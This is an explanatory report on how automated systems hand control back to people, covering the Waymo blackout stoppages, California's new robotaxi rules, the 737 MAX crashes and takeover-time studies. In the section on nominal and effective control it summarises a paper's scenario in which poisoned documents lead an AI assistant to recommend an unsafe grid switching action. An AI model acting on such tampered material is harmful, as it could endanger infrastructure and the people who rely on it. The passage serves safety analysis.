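| Next day | Service resumes, except in limited areas still without power |

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a request for a remote assistant to confirm that it can go. The assistant gives the car information or advice but doesn't steer it. The car waits for the answer, which normally comes quickly. Waymo's lawyer told regulators at the California Public Utilities Commission's *Prehearing Conference* (2026) that the company had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages.

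Waymo's cars crossed most dark signals without trouble. They got through more than 7,000 that day, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a Waymo blog post from the following week. But 829 cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m., and they made 1,593 stops, nearly two per car, in which the car stood for at least two minutes and needed outside help to continue. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest.

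The 96% figure reflects how the stops ended, so a two-minute stop counts the same as a forty-minute one. Even if every stop had lasted only two minutes, the cars would have stood still for a combined 53 hours. The judge had asked how long the stoppages went on before Waymo took corrective action. In response, the filing gives a timeline for the whole fleet but no durations for individual stops.

#### The city's account

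Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for legislators. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally to demand that the company take its cars off the streets.

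At a city hearing on 2 March, a supervisor showed video of fire engines and buses stuck behind stopped Waymos. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that a deputy fire chief said a car encroached on a scene where his crew was already working, and a firefighter had to leave the job to deal with it. A Waymo manager took "full responsibility for the communication gaps" that evening.

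City officials said that people had to move more than 60 cars manually, which is consistent with Waymo's figures (4% of 1,593 is about 64). The two sides differ more over the burden on emergency crews. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had disengaged a car and moved it. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency department, as saying that responders were becoming "default roadside assistance" for robotaxis. Both accounts could be accurate. Waymo's own staff may have retrieved most of the 60 cars, and Carroll was describing a trend as well as one night. Waymo's two cases also exclude any fire engine that had to wait for a car to move by itself.

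#### Did dark signals cause all the stops?

Waymo objects that the 1,593 stops don't measure its effect on traffic. Some may have come from congestion, erratic drivers or an ordinary wait behind a stopped vehicle. The company adds that without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be sure the car needed help.

The objection is fair as a defence of the driving software, because a car stuck in someone else's traffic jam hasn't malfunctioned. However, Waymo doesn't break down the stops by cause. The number of stops on an ordinary Saturday would allow a rough estimate of how many the outage added, but Waymo treats its regular figures as trade secrets. On 9 January, its lawyer wouldn't give regulators even the blackout total in public, arguing that anyone who compared it with a map of dark traffic signals could work out how heavily Waymo uses its fleet. Mark Gruberg of the San Francisco Taxi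 Workers Alliance replied that the public's need to know what happens in an emergency outweighs such a claim. Waymo released the total three weeks later as a voluntary exception.

The cause of each stop matters less for emergency planning, because a car that blocks a fire engine delays it just as long whether the car is waiting for an assistant or for the traffic ahead.

### How a backlog grows

Waymo's filing doesn't give the number of remote assistants on duty or the rate of requests, so these figures are illustrative. Suppose 400 cars share ten assistants and each request takes one minute to handle. The team can then answer ten requests a minute. If each car sends a request about once every 50 minutes on an ordinary evening, the fleet sends eight a minute, and the team keeps up.

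In a blackout, each moving car asks about once every 31 minutes. The team now receives 13 requests a minute, three more than it can answer, so a queue forms. It grows more slowly as time passes because a waiting car sends no new requests. If N cars are waiting, the queue changes each minute by:

0.0325 × (400 − N) − 10

The 0.0325 is the number of requests that each moving car sends per minute (13 ÷ 400).

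| Time since the surge began | Cars waiting | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 26 | 2.6 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 44 | 4.4 minutes |
| 55 minutes | 77 | 7.7 minutes |
| Where the queue levels off | 92 | 9.2 minutes |

The queue stops growing only when nearly a quarter of the fleet is stopped in the road. If requests return to their ordinary rate after 55 minutes, the team still needs almost half an hour to clear the queue.

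Each car in this example requests help only 1.6 times as often as usual. On a normal day, the cars run into difficulties at different times, so a small team can serve a large fleet. In a blackout, they all run into the same difficulty at once, which is a common-cause failure.

More staff would help, and 13 assistants could just keep up with this surge. But Gruberg doubted that any company could have enough remote operators for emergencies that come without warning, and a major earthquake would require far more of them than a blackout. Tesla's representative told the same conference that the blackout hadn't affected its ride service, whose cars still have a human in the driver's seat. Keeping a driver in every car as a fallback is expensive, but the number of drivers grows with the fleet.

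#### Cars that block each other

Smith suspected that Waymo's handling of the queue had added to the delays caused by the shortage of assistants. He had seen inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests elsewhere in the industry. Pictures from the blackout showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and he suggested that this is hard to untangle if the company treats each car independently.

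Suppose three cars are waiting in one lane and an assistant answers the rear car first. That car is cleared to go but can't move, and it may have to send another request later. If a fifth of all answers are wasted in this way, the team in the example gives eight useful answers a minute. The queue then levels off at about 154 cars instead of 92, and the wait rises from 9 minutes to 19.

Smith labelled these ideas speculation. Waymo has since confirmed that it received more requests than its assistants could answer quickly, but its filing doesn't describe the order in which they answered. Smith also suggested that the cars might have rejected the advice they received, which Waymo's account neither confirms nor rules out.

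If he is right about the queue, part of the remedy is simple. The software could group requests by junction and put the front car's request first. An assistant who has confirmed that a signal is dark could confirm it for every car waiting there at once, though each car would still have to judge its own gap in the traffic.

### The missing entry criterion

By 5 p.m., some signals had been dark for five hours, and Waymo had been bringing cars back from the streets for two hours because of power failures at its own facilities. Yet the filing mentions no measured condition that would have put the fleet into a degraded mode. Waymo suspended rides 55 minutes after the surge began, because of conditions on the street.

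Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure" because Waymo couldn't handle so many cars that needed help at once. He thought the company should have suspended the service as soon as its cars started having trouble. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

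Suspending a taxi service also leaves people with fewer ways to travel when other transport is failing. Fortune spoke to a resident who needed a car to the airport because his train station had closed. He took an Uber, whose driver had to swerve between five Waymos crowding the junction outside his flat. If Waymo had suspended service at noon, the city would have lost its rides for five hours when, by the company's account, the cars were operating adequately.

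The load on the remote team would be a better entry criterion than the outage. In the illustrative fleet, the wait for an answer passes two minutes about seven and a half minutes after the surge begins. An alert on the request rate could go off sooner, once the rate stays above ten a minute. Waymo could then have refused new trips into the affected area while cars already there finished theirs, and kept full suspension as the next step.

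Waymo has since added such an alert, which goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so that staff can respond earlier. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces the number of requests they send. At the March hearing, its director of product management said that in a regionwide outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights.

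The second change should do more than the first, because it reduces the number of requests, while an alert only gives staff more time to deal with the queue. In the example, the blackout adds five requests a minute to the usual eight. If the new setting removes four of those five, the team receives nine a minute and no lasting queue forms.

But the setting also removes a safeguard. Waymo introduced the confirmation checks to stop cars entering junctions when they shouldn't, and the cars now make more of those decisions alone. The company's record of 7,000 crossings is encouraging, but an assistant confirmed some of them. A count of near misses at dark signals, with and without confirmation, would be stronger evidence.

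Smith pointed out that if the outage had taken down all wireless communication, the robotaxis couldn't have received remote help. They also couldn't have received a blackout setting unless Waymo had sent it before the network failed. A car that loses its connection therefore needs its own rule for dark traffic signals and a way to reach the kerb without remote help.

Waymo doesn't publish the alert's threshold, who must act on the alert, or what ends the blackout setting. It told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the current rulemaking to address.

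### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Police in Wuhan began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, were blocking roads. No one was injured, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic police officer said in a video that at least 100 cars were involved, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

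The officer said that passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to get out into heavy traffic and called the police instead. Local media reported that some stayed inside for nearly two hours. Gioino adds that cars had stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, where passengers have nowhere safe to walk. Stopping there may prevent a crash but still leave passengers at risk from the traffic around them.

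Very little is known about the cause. The police called it a "system failure", which could mean a fault in the cars' software, a central server or the communication network. The investigation was still open on 1 April. So many cars stopping at about the same time suggests that something they shared had failed, but doesn't show what.

| | San Francisco | Wuhan |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 829 cars in the area, 1,593 stops | At least 100 cars |
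| Known trigger | Power cut, then a surge in requests to remote staff | "System failure"; investigation open on 1 April |
| Warning | Dark signals from noon, surge at about 5 p.m. | None reported |
| How cars got moving | Over 96% of stops ended with the car driving on | Not reported |

The difference in triggers affects how the fallback should be designed. Waymo's changes reduce the load on a remote team that was still working. They wouldn't help if a fleet's central system failed completely, because no alert or blackout setting could reach the cars. The fleet would then depend on what each car can do alone, and on having enough people nearby to retrieve the cars that can't move.

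A few weeks later, China suspended new permits for autonomous driving nationwide, according to Gioino, who cites Bloomberg. Companies couldn't add cars to their fleets, start new tests or expand to more cities. As described, the suspension left existing cars on the road, so a city with a large fleet would still face the same risk until the company fixed the fault.

### California's emergency rules

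California's DMV adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. The department had published a first draft in August 2024, before the blackout, and many of the emergency provisions carry out a state law passed that year, AB 1777. Some provisions took effect immediately. The emergency-response duties took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

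| Power | Who may use it | Time limit for the response | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency geofence | Dispatchers, police, firefighters, medical crews | Company directs its fleet within two minutes | The time the official sets, with possible extensions |
| Phone line and voice link in the car | The same officials | Remote staff answer within 30 seconds | Not applicable |
| Manual override, if the car has one | Police and firefighters | Not given | Not given |
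| Restriction of a fleet | DMV | Immediate for an imminent hazard | DMV is satisfied that the company has dealt with the problem |

#### The two-minute geofence

An emergency geofencing message is an order for a company's cars to leave or avoid a place, identified for example by its address or junction. The company must pass the order to its fleet within two minutes. The rule sets no deadline for the cars to leave, and a car in a traffic jam may take much longer than that to get out.

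California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* reports that this wording followed an objection from some stakeholders, who considered the draft inconsistent with AB 1777 because it went beyond what the law required. The DMV changed the definition of the area to match the law, under which a company "must issue direction" to its fleet. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes a stricter rule, stating that any car inside the zone must exit and that violations may lead to permit restrictions or suspension. A company that sent the order in time but whose cars stayed stuck could face a dispute over which version applies.

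A geofence suits a fire or a crime scene, where a few cars have to leave a few streets. On 20 December, an order to leave the whole blacked-out area could have added to the backlog. If each of the 400 cars in the earlier example had to cross five dark junctions to get out, and one crossing in ten led to a request, the ten assistants would have 200 more requests, or 20 minutes of work, on top of the existing queue. Waymo instead told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to the depots in waves. An official who needs one street clear should name only that street. A citywide emergency needs an agreed plan to park the fleet.

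Cities also have to prepare in advance. After an official gives notice of wanting to use geofencing messages, a company has 30 business days to supply the necessary information, so a city that first gives notice during an emergency may have to rely on phone calls instead.

#### Thirty seconds to reach a person

The telephone line should now work better, because a company must staff a dedicated emergency line whenever its cars are on public roads, and someone who knows the car's situation must answer within 30 seconds. Officials standing near a car must be able to reach remote staff just as quickly through a voice link. The remote staff must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or have it move as the official directs.

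This rule limits how long the company can take to answer a call, so a dispatcher shouldn't have to wait on hold for 53 minutes, but it sets no limit for clearing the road. If the same assistants handle both calls and the cars' own requests, every call also leaves them less time for those requests, so a separate team would be safer.

The DMV's announcement lists access to manual override systems among its highlights, but the rule applies only if the car "is equipped with an override system". In that case, police and firefighters must be able to use it to immobilise or move the car, and the company must train them. An override would have saved time for the firefighter who had to deal with a Waymo at an emergency scene. It wouldn't resolve Carroll's complaint, though, because responders would still have to move the robotaxi, even if doing so were easier.

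These duties apply to vehicles under 10,001 pounds. The same rules opened California's roads to heavier driverless trucks, which can block far more of a street. Companies that run these trucks must also provide the 30-second phone line, under a separate provision.

#### Standards for remote staff

Remote assistants need training for their task and a valid driving licence. Remote drivers must also have held a licence for at least three years and have no points for negligent driving. Both groups must be able to bring a car to a controlled stop and follow instructions from first responders. A foreign licence is valid, so they can work outside the United States. Remote drivers of heavy vehicles may drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour working period, but according to the Assembly's paper, remote drivers of other vehicles have no such limit.

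The paper's summary covers who may do the work but doesn't list a minimum number of assistants for each car. The shortage on 20 December was in capacity, so better-qualified assistants would have faced the same queue. The testing rules are more relevant to this problem because they require a company to submit a safety case, a structured argument that its system is acceptably safe. The safety case must describe what triggers a request for remote help and how quickly staff respond. The DMV could use it to ask how long the response takes when a third of a city loses power.

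#### Restricting a fleet

Before April, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. In August 2023, cars from General Motors' Cruise blocked emergency crews, and one collided with a fire engine. The department didn't want to shut Cruise down, so it negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the company's fleet.

It can now order such a cut itself. It may limit the number of cars in an area, the hours they run or the conditions they drive in, or require a person on board. The order takes effect immediately if there is an imminent hazard, meaning that severe injury is substantially likely before an investigation could finish. The company can ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force until then. To get the restriction lifted, the company must submit data on how it has dealt with the problem.

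These are the intermediate steps that a graduated set of operating modes needs, but the rules leave the thresholds to the department's judgment. They don't specify how many blocked roads justify a restriction or what data are required to lift it. At the January conference, a union representing gig drivers had asked the utilities commission for clearer standards for triggering investigations and penalties.

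Since 1 July, police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when a car breaks a traffic law. According to the Assembly's paper, the notice carries no specified penalty, and it is unclear what the DMV will do with one.

The department will also receive quarterly reports of "vehicle immobilizations", which could help it decide when to restrict a fleet. A stop counts only if it happens in an active lane and someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. A car that blocks a junction for 20 minutes and then drives on after an assistant responds doesn't count. If the events of 20 December happened again, the reports would omit more than 1,500 of the 1,593 stops.

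## Whether people can take over: the Boeing 737 MAX and measured handovers

Waymo's remote assistants fell behind because they received too many requests for help at once. But an override that depends on a person can also fail when that person is present, alert and allowed to act. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which happened less than five months apart and killed 346 people, are a well-documented example. The software involved, MCAS, was conventional automation, but any AI system with a manual fallback relies on the same assumption that a person can take control in time and then run the process.

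### MCAS and its cutout switches

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, and they tended to push the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose back down by tilting the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. Pilots also tilt the stabiliser, which they call trimming, so that the aircraft holds its attitude without constant force on the control column.

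The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described the original MCAS design in its September 2019 report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*. MCAS acted when the autopilot was off, the flaps were fully retracted and one sensor's angle-of-attack reading was above a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the stabilizer movement with electric trim switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds after they released the switches.

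Switching off the autopilot is a natural first step for a pilot who distrusts the automation, but on the 737 MAX it met one of the conditions for MCAS to activate.

Two more switches, the stabiliser-trim cutout switches, disconnected the electric motor that moved the stabiliser. This blocked MCAS but also disabled the pilots' own electric trim, so the crew could trim only by turning a cockpit wheel by hand.

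### The reaction assumed in certification

Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would easily recognise the movement, take "immediate action" to relieve the force on the column, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser if the movement continued. These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The NTSB doesn't give a figure in seconds for "immediate".

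Boeing checked the rating with pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it didn't simulate the sensor fault that could cause the movement. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavy and saw the nose drop. In the accidents, the faulty sensor also set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit, and it activated the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall.

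On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push with electric trim, but only partly countered the last few. Earlier they had extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which by design kept MCAS from acting, and then retracted them. MCAS was largely unknown before this accident, so the crew had no obvious reason to keep them extended.

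A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. That captain used the cutout switches, restored power, saw the problem return and cut the power again. The crew then trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. The manual fallback could therefore work in some conditions.

### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

On 10 March 2019, flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi with 157 people on board. The timeline comes from the final report by Ethiopia's accident investigators (EAIB), *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). In the stabiliser column, 4 is neutral, and lower numbers mean the stabiliser is pushing the nose down.

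| Time (UTC) | Event | Stabiliser |
|---|---|---|
| 05:38:44 | Left sensor fails after lift-off and soon reads 74.5°; the right one peaks at 15.3° | About 5.6 |
| 05:40:00 | First MCAS activation, lasting 9 seconds | 4.6 to 2.1 |
| 05:40:14 | Captain trims nose up for 2 seconds | 2.3 |
| 05:40:22 | Second activation; captain stops and reverses it | Back to 2.3 |
| 05:40:38 | Crew use the cutout switches | 2.3 |
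| 05:40:43 | MCAS sends a third command; nothing moves | 2.3 |
| 05:41:49 | First officer tries to trim by hand and soon reports that it isn't working | 2.3 |
| 05:43:11 | With electric trim restored, crew make two brief nose-up inputs | 2.3 |
| 05:43:21 | Fourth activation, lasting 5 seconds | 2.3 to 1.0 |
| 05:43:44 | Recording ends in a dive steeper than 40° | – |

The cutout worked, since the third command had no effect. But the stabiliser was still more than two units further nose-down than before the first activation. While the switches were off, the crew pulled on the column with an average force of 94 pounds (43 kg), and the nose rose only when both pilots pulled.

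The hand wheel has to move the stabiliser against the air pressing on it, and that pressure grows with the square of the airspeed. The right-hand instruments, which the bad sensor didn't affect, showed 267 knots around the first activation and at least 360 knots when the first officer tried the wheel. The pressure had therefore risen by about 80% (360² ÷ 267² ≈ 1.8). Pulling on the column made the wheel even harder to turn, because it deflected the elevators at the back of the stabiliser, which added to the load.

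The aircraft was so fast because its engines had stayed near take-off power for most of the flight. The faulty sensor had corrupted the airspeed data, so the flight computer stopped sending valid commands to the autothrottle, and the crew received no explicit alert that this had happened.

After two and a half minutes, the captain said that the pitch was "not enough", and the cockpit recorder picked up a click like the sound of the switches going back on. Restoring power gave the crew electric trim again but also reconnected MCAS. They pressed the trim switches only briefly, and five seconds later MCAS activated for the last time.

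### Where the investigators disagree

AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reproduces the Ethiopian finding that the probable cause was repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS due to false sensor data. The NTSB doesn't dispute those inputs, but it argued that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures of the time, as quoted in Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

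Flightradar24 reports that the NTSB wanted the probable cause to also include the airline's failure to prepare its crews for uncommanded trim and an object striking the sensor. The NTSB thought the object was most likely a bird and complained that the final report left out its evidence for this. The French investigation agency, BEA, also drew attention to the crew's actions. Because the Ethiopian report omitted the American comments, the NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing them itself.

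The agencies also differ over what the pilots had been told. In November 2018, after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a flight manual change telling crews what to do if a false sensor reading caused repeated nose-down trim. They were to set the switches to cutout and leave them there for the rest of the flight. The NTSB therefore calls the Ethiopian finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading. But Aviation Week reports that regulators required airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions without requiring formal training.

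The flight partly supports both sides. The crew restored electric trim power against the new instruction, and MCAS then put the aircraft into its final dive. But they had first left it off for two and a half minutes, and the only way to trim that the instruction still allowed hadn't worked. A better-prepared crew might have trimmed close to neutral electrically before using the cutout, or reduced engine power to keep the speed down. A designer can't count on every crew to do so with a stall warning shaking the column.

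The NTSB had made the same point in 2019. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said in the NTSB's announcement that neither crew had responded as the manufacturer and the regulator expected. The board made seven recommendations to the FAA:

- Three concerned existing assessments. Boeing, for the 737 MAX, and the makers of other US-certified airliners should consider how every alert that a fault can set off affects the pilots' response, and change designs, procedures or training where necessary. The FAA should tell foreign regulators about this.
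- Two called for better ways to test assumptions about pilots' reactions, and for certification rules that require them.
- Two called for cockpit systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first.

### When manual mode stops working

Manual mode has to work from the state the system is in when people take over. Testing a manual trim wheel in steady flight at moderate speed proves little about whether pilots can turn it in a badly trimmed aircraft at 360 knots. In Simplex terms, the person is a baseline controller whose recoverable region depends on the tools they still have after the override.

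The water tank shows how to calculate it. Suppose again that the level rises by 0.1 m a minute. A technician needs 15 minutes to reach the inlet valve and 5 minutes to close it by hand, during which the inflow averages half its usual rate. The water rises by:

(0.1 × 15) + (½ × 0.1 × 5) = 1.75 m

Manual mode therefore works only if the operator orders it while the water is at least 1.75 m below the rim. In the earlier example, the high alarm sounded at 1.6 m below the rim. An operator who waited for that alarm and then sent a technician would be too late, and only the independent trip could prevent an overflow. The water company could set the alarm to sound at a lower water level, keep someone at the site, or fit a powered valve with a local button.

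The last of these would avoid the problem with Boeing's cutout, which disabled the crew's best tool, electric trim, along with the faulty automation. A switch that blocked only the automatic commands would have left the pilots their trim. For an AI layer, the equivalent is to revoke its permission to write to the controller but keep the motors, displays and remote controls that staff need. An operator who suspects that an attacker has taken over the remote controls would still need the broader cutout, and should know beforehand in which states it is safe to use.

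### How quickly drivers take over

Researchers have measured handovers far more often in self-driving cars than in most other fields. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. In each study, a car drove itself until it asked the driver to take over or something dangerous happened, and the researchers timed how long the driver took to brake, steer or press a button. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and only five used real cars.

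The studies yielded 520 averages, one for each group of drivers under each set of conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. This table gives the average differences in experiments that compared two conditions directly.

| Comparison | Difference in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Warning by sight only, rather than by sound or vibration* | 1.41 s slower |
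| More time available | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, rather than alert with no other task* | 1.19 s slower |
| No request to take over | 0.58 s slower |
| Other traffic nearby* | 0.49 s slower |
| Watching or reading something, hands free | 0.29 s slower |
| Second takeover, rather than first | 1.00 s faster |

Rows with an asterisk are based on five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect. Researchers are still studying side tasks. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time*, a meta-analysis of 42 papers, classifies them by their visual, auditory, manual and mental demands.

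Drivers with more time to take over respond more slowly, partly because they don't need to hurry. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future research should separate people's ability to take over from their motivation to do so quickly. An earlier review they cite found that takeovers were slower but better when drivers had more time. A fast response is therefore a poor goal by itself, since the driver may have grabbed the wheel before looking around.

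#### Why 2.7 seconds is the wrong figure to plan with

The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds measures the spread between group averages, and individual drivers vary more. Martens and Zhang (2020) warn in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that some people may have taken much longer than the averages suggest, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. Conditions with longer averages also tend to have wider spreads. In the slowest condition, drivers had a 60-second countdown and took 19.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds. A driver two standard deviations slower than average would have needed about 38 seconds.

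Earlier reviews therefore recommended much more than 3 seconds. According to one, anything under 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, and according to another, 10 seconds is adequate.

The figure also measures only the first action. On flight 302, a takeover study would have recorded a success 14 seconds after MCAS first acted, when the captain, who was already flying by hand, countered it with electric trim. The crew isolated MCAS after 38 seconds but never regained stable control.

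A control-room operator will usually need longer than a driver even for the first step. A driver can see the obstacle and mainly has to choose between braking and steering, while a grid operator has to work out from screens whether the dispatch software, a sensor or the network itself is at fault. The driving results are useful for comparing designs, such as audible and purely visual alarms, but each plant has to measure its own times. It should record when staff first act, when they identify the fault and when the process is stable, and use the time to a stable process in the time budget.

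### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why takeovers might get worse as automation improves. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator, who must also watch the automation and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching a process in which almost nothing happens. They also lose manual skills they don't use, but a takeover requires more skill than routine operation did because the process is already behaving abnormally.

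Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that staff in manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over because of an alarm has to act without that preparation.

Suppose an AI system hands over control once a year and five teams share the shifts. Each team then handles a real takeover about once every five years. If a better system hands over once every five years, each team handles one about every 25 years, and most operators will have no experience of a real takeover when one happens.

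The older system may still have been less safe overall. If staff at a plant handle ten handovers a year and fail at 5% of them, they fail once every two years on average. If automation reduces this to one handover a year but raises the failure rate to 20%, they fail once every five years. The plant is safer overall, even though each handover is four times as likely to fail. Operators who look only at the overall improvement may cut the training that staff need for the remaining handovers.

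#### Doctors after routine AI use

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied whether experienced doctors lost skill after four Polish clinics introduced AI that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy. Their paper, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, published in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

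Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

A loss of skill is harder to establish. The study was observational and had no comparison group of clinics that never adopted AI, so patients, workload or procedures may have changed at the same time. One possible sign of such a change is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations that used AI, which is also below the earlier rate without it. If AI helps doctors find more adenomas, something else may have lowered detection across the clinics. The doctors' skill may also have fallen, with AI making up only part of the loss.

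Even if AI use caused the drop, the doctors may have become less attentive without losing any ability. Someone who expects the software to point out growths may search less carefully on a day without it. This habit could fade within a few examinations once the software is gone, whereas lost skill takes practice to rebuild. A study could tell the two apart by withdrawing the AI for several weeks and tracking whether detection recovers. For now, the result is a good reason for infrastructure operators to measure manual performance before they introduce AI, so they can notice a decline.

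### Nominal and effective control

A person has nominal control if the procedure gives them the authority and a switch. To have effective control, they must also be able to notice the problem, understand it and correct it in time with the tools they have left. The crew of flight 302 had full authority over the aircraft throughout.

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) lists automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily), unsafe handovers and decisions at machine speed among the ways people lose effective control of AI in infrastructure. In its grid scenario, an attacker tampers with documents that an AI assistant consults. The assistant then recommends an unsafe switching action that looks consistent with procedure, and an operator who is short of time and tired of alarms accepts it, so the human approval step fails to stop the action. The paper is a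 conceptual framework without measurements, but one of its proposed criteria, the time from detecting a failure to containing it, can be measured.

A plant could measure this by testing its operators with a false but plausible recommendation. If nine out of ten approve it, the approval step provides little protection.

### Four ways to improve a takeover

**Manual drills.** Drivers were a second faster at their second takeover, which suggests that even one rehearsal helps, though they often repeated the same scenario. The captain of flight 302 had his last simulator check on 1 October 2018, four weeks before the Lion Air crash and five weeks before the FAA's new instructions. According to records cited by the EAIB, he received at most written guidance after that check. Drills like those proposed for chemical plants should include the false alarms and bad readings that a real fault would cause.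 They should also start from the worst state in which staff might have to take over, because starting from steady operation would repeat the mistake in Boeing's simulator tests. Bainbridge's objection that people cannot rehearse unforeseen faults still applies.

**Staged handover.** The automation can warn people early and keep the process steady while they catch up. In the tank's "AI restricted" mode, operators approve each target before it takes effect, so they already know the recent history if they have to take over fully. This suits gradual problems such as a worsening forecast. It helps little when a fault is sudden or the automation can't detect its own failure. MCAS acted on the false reading without giving any warning first.

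The NTSB's proposed diagnostic tools would have addressed the confusion in both cockpits, where one bad sensor set off several seemingly unrelated alarms. But an aid that uses the same faulty data can also be wrong. On flight 302, the sensor also corrupted the left-hand airspeed, altitude and pitch guidance. A message that the left and right sensors differed by 59° would have been more useful than a sophisticated diagnosis based on the left one. An AI assistant that explains the emergency also brings back automation bias, so it should show the readings behind its advice.

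**Putting automatic fallback first** is the most convincing of the four for fast faults. The two sensors on flight 302 began to disagree 76 seconds before MCAS first acted. Software that compared them could have kept MCAS switched off without determining which was right. The crew would still have had false warnings, but no nose-down trim. An AI layer can lose its authority in the same way when its inputs conflict, before anyone has to diagnose the fault.

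People are still needed after an automatic fallback, because someone eventually has to repair the fault and may have to run the process by hand in the meantime. Automatic fallback also gives them even less practice. But it can give them hours instead of seconds to act, if the fallback can last that long. If the tank's safety system shuts the inlet with four hours of water in store, the night shift has four hours to restore supply manually. If a drill shows that they need five, the town needs a larger reserve or a fallback that can refill the tank automatically.

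## Break-glass access: hospital records, Knight Capital and the 2021 Facebook outage

Break-glass access is emergency authority that bypasses normal permissions. The night shift may need it to run a tank by hand, because their normal permissions may not let them move the valve, or the login system may have failed along with the AI. Only named people may use it, the system logs what they do, and someone reviews each use afterwards. The name comes from fire alarms behind glass, which people can break quickly but not without being noticed.

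### Emergency access to hospital records

Hospital staff can normally open only certain patients' records. If an unconscious patient arrives on a ward that has never treated them, the doctor can't wait for an administrator to grant access, so the doctor enters a reason and the system opens the record and logs the access. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a Norwegian doctoral thesis, explains that care is often too unpredictable for strict access rules, and that in a crisis the need for information comes before privacy.

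In the United States, 45 CFR 164.312 (*Technical safeguards* in the eCFR) requires hospitals and others who hold electronic health records to have a procedure for obtaining necessary information during an emergency. They must also give each user a unique identity, and record and examine activity in their systems. Automatic logoff after a period of inactivity is "addressable", meaning an organisation may do something else if it documents why logoff isn't reasonable. The rule doesn't specify who may use emergency access, whether they must give a reason, or how soon anyone must review it.

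*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the logs of a hospital record system that relied heavily on exceptions to its normal access rules. Staff used these so often and so widely that they no longer counted as exceptions, and the log was too large to audit for misuse. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study, possibly the same one, in which staff authorised themselves to open about half of 100,000 patient records. The 12,298 people who did so were about 45% of the system's users.

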